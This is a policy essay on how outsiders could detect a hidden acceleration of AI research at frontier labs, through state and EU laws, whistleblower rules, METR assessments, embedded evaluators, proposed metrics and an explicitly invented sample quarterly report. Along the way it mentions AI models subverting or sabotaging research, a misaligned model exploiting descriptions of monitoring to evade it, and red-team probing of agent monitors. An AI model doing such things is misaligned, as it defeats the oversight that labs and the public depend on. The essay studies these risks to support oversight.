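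In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the state's AI safety law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes rules on the auditor's independence, including its financial ties, but the developer still hires the auditor. The audit results become public. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The larger fine equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

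The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the makers of the most capable models a voluntary way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory reports on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on sale, and normally updates the report on its most capable model at least every six months. The report goes to officials, and the public may get only a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish their release reports.

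One part of the Code comes close to covering the pace of AI progress. Signatories sort each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. If a company has tiers for automated research, officials could compare its successive estimates to see whether the date was getting closer. But the company makes the estimates itself, and outsiders may never see them.

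### Models that stay outside Europe

The AI Act applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, but it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If a lab uses a model internally in California for six months and then sells it in Europe, the Code's report should cover risks from that use but may not arrive until launch.

If the lab never sells the model in Europe, the Act probably doesn't apply, though a regulator might find grounds in the preamble to argue that it does. The preamble says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are "not essential" for providing a product or service to others, and when nobody's rights are affected. A regulator could argue that a model doing most of the research behind a product sold in Europe is essential to that product. The lab could reply that research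 comes before the product and that the Act exempts research. The regulator's argument appears to be untested, so Europe can't count on the Act to reveal a takeoff in an American lab.

### What the reports leave out

None of these rules requires a lab to disclose how much its research has sped up. The CSET workshop report found that existing disclosure rules did little to reveal the pace of automated research, and the state laws that have emerged since have the same gap. A lab could triple its research speed and still truthfully tell California every quarter that the risk of catastrophe from internal use was low.

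An outside evaluator can agree with a lab about risk but not about pace. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's view of the risk but not its public account of the speedup. Even if the quarterly summaries covered pace, officials could be three months behind by the time the next one arrived.

The laws might still expose a speedup indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both treat AI's ability to accelerate research as a risk. If either company dropped that category, it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days. But the companies also decide how to measure acceleration, so a lab whose estimate is just below its own threshold can comply while disclosing very little.

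California's attorney general has complained about a lack of information even on safety. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He sued under public nuisance and unfair competition law, not SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the true extent of OpenAI's legal violations is unknown, partly because of its "lack of transparency". OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has.

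### Whistleblowers and legal conduct

An employee could tell outsiders that AI is speeding up a lab's research, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or danger, and speeding up research is legal. SB 53 protects employees who report legal conduct if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

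This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices that experiments are finishing three times faster may not qualify. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. A safety researcher would therefore have some protection for warning officials that the speedup was dangerous, but little for disclosing it simply because they thought the public should know.

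Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and send summaries to directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that Illinois employees can also use the attorney general's hotline, and that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general employment law does, however, protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but this again excludes reports of a speedup that breaks no rule.

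Even talking to an evaluator may be risky for employees. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its sensitive-information policies. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

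### METR's assessment of four labs

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before launch misses the dangers of using it internally. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess their internal use of AI over one month, whether or not they were about to release anything. If METR repeats this regularly, a lab can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model unreleased.

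The companies took part voluntarily. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI. All of them also supplied information on trends in the pace of progress, including Google and Meta, which do not appear to publish such figures. METR's executive summary does not estimate the pace at any of the four companies, because the assessment was about whether AI agents could operate without permission. METR judged that risk to be limited but growing.

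Companies could not veto the report, but they decided which of their non-public information METR could use. Until they approved its use, they could also withdraw without public notice. A lab in the middle of a takeoff could therefore have withdrawn without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader trying to work out which lab was moving fastest would have wanted those comparisons.

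The report came out on 19 May, about two months after the assessment period ended. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Apollo Research argued for such placements in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before launch. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

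On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump had presented. It encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

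It is also unclear what an auditor would check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argued that talk of auditing was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. A research speedup is hard to measure too, but METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that evaluators with enough access can at least put a range on it.

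Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published detailed arrangements since then, and both connect them to the accord.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

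METR has fewer financial ties. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though labs give it free use of their models, according to KSL. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six of them got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

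Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began well before this pledge and was separate from it, McCandlish said, according to ETV Bharat. The study therefore does not guarantee that the embedded evaluators will examine research speed or be able to publish what they find.

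#### OpenAI

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Apollo Research will study whether models work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme but said it fell short of what Altman had promised.

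None of the four is responsible for measuring how fast research is moving, and the limits on access would make that difficult anyway. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

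Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters for detecting a takeoff because Anthropic's automation index and METR's account of staff productivity both used evidence from Slack. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

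Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will have six weeks of access, starting in early December 2026, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If it discovered that such a model was doing most of OpenAI's research, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

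## Proposals for publishing research speedups

Outside evaluators have measured the pace of a lab's research only with the lab's consent, and not on a regular schedule. METR lists four risk assessments of AI companies between March and August 2026, each on a different subject, so their results can't show a trend. Several groups of researchers have proposed regular reports, and OpenAI has called for a law that would require labs to share such measurements.

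Some of the demand comes from employees of frontier labs, more than 1,300 of whom asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A government could hardly control the pace of research without a way to measure it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the employees' argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI progress.

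### The CSET indicators

Participants in the CSET workshop listed and ranked possible signs of automated research. Toner and colleagues published 14 indicators drawn from that list. They marked six as easy to collect now and six as especially valuable, with three in both groups.

| | Especially valuable | Other indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to collect now | Length of tasks AI can complete; pace of AI research; researchers' impressions | Tests of engineering; tests of running experiments; gap between internal and released models |
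| Harder to collect | Ability to handle messy tasks; ability to learn on the job; size and difficulty of the tasks staff give to AI | Tests of proposing ideas; tests of setting strategy; division of research spending; hiring and layoffs; changes in what research work consists of |

Of the proposed metrics, the pace of AI research comes closest to measuring a speedup. Some companies already track how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of a model's errors on its training data. Researchers' impressions are easy to collect, but programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own work.

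A lab could report how often people intervene in tasks that staff give to AI, and the fraction of its improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

Toner and colleagues did not mark the release gap as especially valuable, and outsiders can learn little about research from it alone. It is much more useful with a measure of the pace of progress, because the progress hidden from the public is roughly the pace multiplied by the gap.

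### The metrics closest to a speedup

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and judge how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be. Five come from experiments on AI models: scores on research tasks, comparisons with people and human-AI teams, attempts to get sabotage past a company's safeguards, tests for misaligned behaviour, and compute efficiency. Two come from staff surveys about productivity and AI's role in major decisions. Three track daily work: how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI's output contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. The last four describe the organisation: headcount, the distribution of compute, compute's share of spending, and a list of what AI may do without approval.

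About half of these concern whether people can still oversee the research. Five say more about its speed.

Compute efficiency comes closest. It measures how much less compute a lab needs each year to reach a given test score. If the lab needs half as much as a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Comparing the gain with the old rate turns it into a speed:

pace of algorithmic progress = log(gain in efficiency) / log(gain at the old pace over the same period)

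If algorithms used to triple in efficiency every year, a ninefold gain (3 × 3) in one year is two years' worth of progress.

This metric can miss a plateau. The compute needed to score 50 percent on a test could fall every year while the best achievable score stays at 75 percent. Growth in compute can also be mistaken for better research, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A lab with no new ideas could therefore report faster gains by training larger models. An accurate estimate might also require training models that the company has no other use for.

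A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. If people spent less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing AI and checking its work, that would be strong evidence of automation. It would be weaker evidence that research had sped up, because the software can't record time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and an hour of checking may take more effort than an hour of coding.

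The distribution of compute shows how many operations go to training, experiments, testing, internal use of models and serving customers. Comparing internal use with customers' use helps distinguish automation from ordinary growth. If both triple, the company may just be getting bigger, but if internal use triples while customers' use stays level, its staff or AI agents are probably doing more with the models. Labs already track their compute closely to control costs, but rivals could learn a lot from published figures.

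The capital share is simpler to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80 percent. If it doubles its spending on compute, the share rises to 16 / 18, or 89 percent, whether it uses the new chips for thousands of AI researchers or for one larger training run. Data on how the lab divides its compute would help distinguish the two cases.

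Headcount may be the slowest of the five to respond. AI could let fewer people do the same research, but Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because people will be doing what AI still can't, so a lab might keep hiring researchers well into a takeoff. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how much researchers' performance varies, since people who use AI well may far outperform their colleagues. Salaries, compute budgets and counts of code can serve as rough measures of performance, but they don't capture the value of a good idea.

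| Metric | How feasible | How sensitive | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Larger training runs, better data |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | New company priorities |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand, investors |
| Capital share | High | Moderate | Chip prices, waste |
| Headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding, the job market |

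Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics change only after automation has happened. A small change in the share of work automated can also have a large effect on research speed. If AI does 95 percent of the work instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, research runs 20 times as fast. Automating the last 5 percent would remove the limit that human work places on that speed.

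### From measurements to regular reports

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the models a lab uses for its own research and operations, including those that customers can also use. Under the narrower definition from Stix and colleagues, which covers only models exclusive to the lab, reporting could stop when a model goes on sale, even if it still did most of the lab's research.

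| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; differences from public models; share of internal computing that runs internal models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work without human direction for seconds, hours or days |
| Safety measures | How the lab monitors the models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards |
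| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access; plans for responding to worrying behaviour |

Because full disclosure would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures: what behaviour a lab monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the difference between internal and public models bears directly on a hidden takeoff, and they ask for only a broad description of it. A lab could make all four disclosures without revealing how fast its research is moving.

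Their schedule would work better for reporting a speedup. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because labs publish system cards only when they release something. The lab would publish the report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changed significantly. One definition of a significant change is anything that invalidates the lab's published argument that its models are safe. A report on research speed could use a number as the trigger, such as progress at 1.5 times the old pace.

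Stix and colleagues propose that labs disclose information even earlier. A lab would write a system card before its staff began using a model, and share it with the employees who had access and with selected government agencies. A board of independent experts or officials would decide whether staff could use the model. The public would get only an outline of the safeguards.

According to the AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has also suggested that labs share more about their training processes and internal capabilities, including those of unreleased models. Labs could share this information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

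These plans rely on different incentives. Charnock and colleagues expect some companies to want a reputation for better practices than their rivals, and cite evidence that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer electricity, physical security or faster permits in return for information. A lab concerned about its reputation might publish good figures, but would have a reason to withhold alarming ones.

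OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require frontier labs to share measurements of their progress towards recursive self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would check the measurements periodically, and labs would publish redacted reports on how they track this progress. CAISI would first have to develop reliable methods. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release.

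In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane also called on governments to agree on common measures of progress and on when development should slow or stop.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported criticism of the offer from Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But Lehane, writing the same day, listed independent audits in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported. OpenAI's plan would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed a weak version, states could lose the quarterly summaries that labs already have to send them before a better replacement existed.

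### Different versions for different readers

Most of these proposals would give officials and auditors more than the public. No single proposal sets out all of the following tiers, but they fit together roughly like this:

| Reader | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research pace within a broad range; release gap; outline of safeguards | Every quarter |
| Auditors | Test results, compute records and definitions, under a confidentiality agreement | Before each report |
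| Government | Exact figures, internal models' capabilities, forecasts | Every quarter, and soon after any sharp change |

The public version could report a lab's research pace as below 1.5 times, 1.5 to 3 times, or above 3 times its earlier pace. A rival would learn little about how to copy the lab's methods, but everyone would know if the lab's pace moved into a higher range.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might combine confidential figures into an average for the whole industry. This protects each company, but it could also hide a takeoff. If one of five labs triples its pace and the others don't speed up, the average is 1.4 times the old pace.

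If a government kept the exact figures secret, the public would depend on officials to act in time and couldn't tell whether there was anything to act on. Charnock and colleagues would let labs decide, for now, which details to publish and which to share privately. A lab that wanted to hide an acceleration could put all the useful figures in the private version.

### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a speedup could help a lab's rivals even if it reveals no methods. They would learn that a large acceleration is possible, and could use the news to raise money to attempt their own. Publishing a range instead of an exact figure, or waiting a short time before publishing, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Secrecy may not work well against determined rivals anyway. During the Second World War, Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American bomb project while most members of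 Congress knew nothing about it.

Stix and colleagues want the public to get little detail because rivals might speed up in response, while OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could make competition worse. Which is right depends on what labs believe about each other. Accurate figures could calm labs that already assume their rivals are racing ahead, but alarm labs that underestimate their rivals. Nobody seems to have good evidence on which belief is more common.

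Security is a stronger reason to withhold details of safeguards than a measurement of pace. An attacker or a misaligned model could use a description of a lab's monitoring system to get around it. Charnock and colleagues recommend secure channels and general public summaries. They also point out that outside scrutiny can improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

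Criminals might likewise learn from a report which dangerous tasks an unreleased model could do, and decide to steal it. The release gap and compute efficiency reveal much less about those tasks. Secrecy also carries a risk, since a few insiders could misuse a powerful model that nobody outside knows about. Stix and colleagues worry that insiders could use such a model to try to overthrow a government.

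Labs could also manipulate the figures by training models for the chosen test or counting research compute as something else. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and Toner and colleagues that companies may select information that attracts investors. An auditor with a private test and access to compute records could catch some of this. Charnock and colleagues think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report could later be used as evidence against them. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic's public risk report in August could understate its speedup without saying anything false.

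A lab can mislead readers without saying anything false by publishing only the measures that look good. A fixed list of measures with fixed definitions would make the gaps obvious, especially if the lab had to write "not measured" next to anything it left out. METR warned, and Charnock and colleagues repeat, that a lab required to disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to measure. Disclosure rules would therefore also have to require labs to take the measurements.

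Toner and colleagues add that a legal duty could make informal conversations less candid and lock in questions that soon become outdated. They suggest that officials also use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. But voluntary exchanges are not always candid either. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, one of METR's evaluators describes how lawyers and communications staff reviewed companies' voluntary answers for the Frontier Risk Report. A compromise would be to require by law only a few figures that labs can calculate from their own records, and leave their interpretation to informal discussion.

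### Sharing internal models, or publishing nearly everything

Two more ambitious proposals would open up the labs' research itself. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that once a lab deploys a model internally, it must also offer that model to researchers at other labs.

The reasoning is that recursive self-improvement gives a lab an advantage in every field, because the lab can use a model that is good at coding to build one that is better at science, medicine or anything else. Labs that refuse to do this lose to labs that do. If rivals could use the same model from the first day, its owner would gain much less from having it early, so it would have less reason to rush towards automated research or to keep the model hidden.

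Labs already treat access to each other's models as important. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access because OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched.

Sharing internal models would largely remove the release gap for rivals, whose researchers could test each model as it arrived and calculate how fast its maker was improving. The public would still depend on those researchers to report what they found, unless a rule gave independent evaluators the same access.

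One objection is that sharing might speed up every lab at once. It would take away the leader's advantage but also give slower labs a better research assistant. The net effect depends on whether labs invest much less in automated research when they have to share the results. Rivals could also copy the shared model through distillation, and more users would mean more chances of theft or misuse. The lab could monitor users and limit what they do, as it can with its own staff, but overly tight restrictions would defeat the purpose of sharing. A lab might also avoid the rule by keeping a model in a permanent "testing" stage while using it for research.

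*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR evaluator, goes further and argues for making nearly all AI research public. The argument draws partly on the evaluator's work on the Frontier Risk Report, where experts outside the small group with full access raised many new points once they saw the material. If research were public from the start, outsiders could look for problems without a company's permission, and many more people could check each other's conclusions.

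Publication would also keep a secret training method from giving its inventor a long lead, so labs would compete more on compute, products and execution. Research might then slow because labs would spend less on finding new methods, or speed up because they could build on each other's discoveries.

The objections about rivals and security apply most strongly to this proposal. A law that bound every American lab could keep those labs roughly equal, but companies elsewhere could read their work without publishing their own. Model weights and especially dangerous biological findings would presumably have to stay private.

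Even complete openness wouldn't make a speedup easy to measure. No group of people could read everything that a lab's thousands of agents produce, and even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR could only estimate a wide range. Outsiders would have the evidence but would still have to agree on how to interpret it.

### A sample quarterly report

Outsiders could learn a lot from three figures if a lab published them every quarter and calculated them the same way each time. The table shows the fourth report from an imaginary lab, and **every figure in it is invented**. The release gap is the time since staff first had a model as good as the best one the public can now use. Compute efficiency is shown as the training compute needed to reach a fixed test score, with the starting amount set to 100. Research compute excludes chips that serve customers.

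| Invented figure | Start of year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gap, in months | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compute needed for the fixed score | 100 | 76 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress (old pace = 1) | – | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Research compute, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 670,000 | 910,000 | 1,220,000 | 1,650,000 |

At the old pace, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about 1.32 times each quarter. In the fourth quarter, the compute needed falls from 25 to 10, a 2.5-fold gain. Progress that quarter is therefore log 2.5 / log 1.32, or about 3.3, times as fast as the old pace. Research compute grows by about 35 percent every quarter, so a surge in chips doesn't explain the change.

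If algorithms and compute each normally supply half of overall progress, and training compute also stays on trend, the lab makes about 18.6 months of progress at the old pace during the year. But the progress hidden from the public grows from 2 months to about 10, so released models improve by only 10 to 11 months' worth. Anyone watching only those models would conclude that the lab had slowed slightly.

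Other combinations of the three figures would mean something else:

| Release gap | Compute efficiency | Research compute | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Improving faster each quarter | On trend | Acceleration that the public can't yet see |
| Steady | Improving faster each quarter | On trend | Acceleration that will soon show in released models |
| Growing | Improving at the old pace | On trend | A safety delay or a commercial decision |
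| Steady | Improving faster each quarter | Growing faster than before | Possibly just more compute |
| Steady | One jump, then the old pace | On trend | A single discovery |

The imaginary lab fits the first row, but an auditor would have to rule out several innocent causes. The lab may have tuned its models to the test, which a private test would reveal. It may have trained a small model on a large model's answers without counting the large model's compute. If its methods save more compute at larger scales, the auditor should repeat the comparison at a fixed scale. A sudden increase in research staff could explain faster progress without any help from AI. The lab may also have moved some chips from one category to another, or held back a model because of an accident.

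Random error also makes a quarterly estimate less precise than an annual one. If each compute figure could be 10 percent too high or too low, the true pace could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 in the second quarter, but from 1.9 to 2.3 over the whole year. A quarterly report gives an earlier warning, but a careful reader would want at least two warnings in a row. If the lab published a month after each quarter ended, the second warning would arrive seven months after the acceleration began. By then the lab would already have made progress that would have taken about 11 months at the old pace.

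The sample leaves out counts of activity, such as experiments per researcher. OpenAI tracks this figure but warns that such numbers are easy to measure and can be hard to interpret. An auditor trying to find out whether AI caused the imaginary lab's acceleration would do better to ask how much compute its internal agents used and how its researchers' work changed over the same four quarters.
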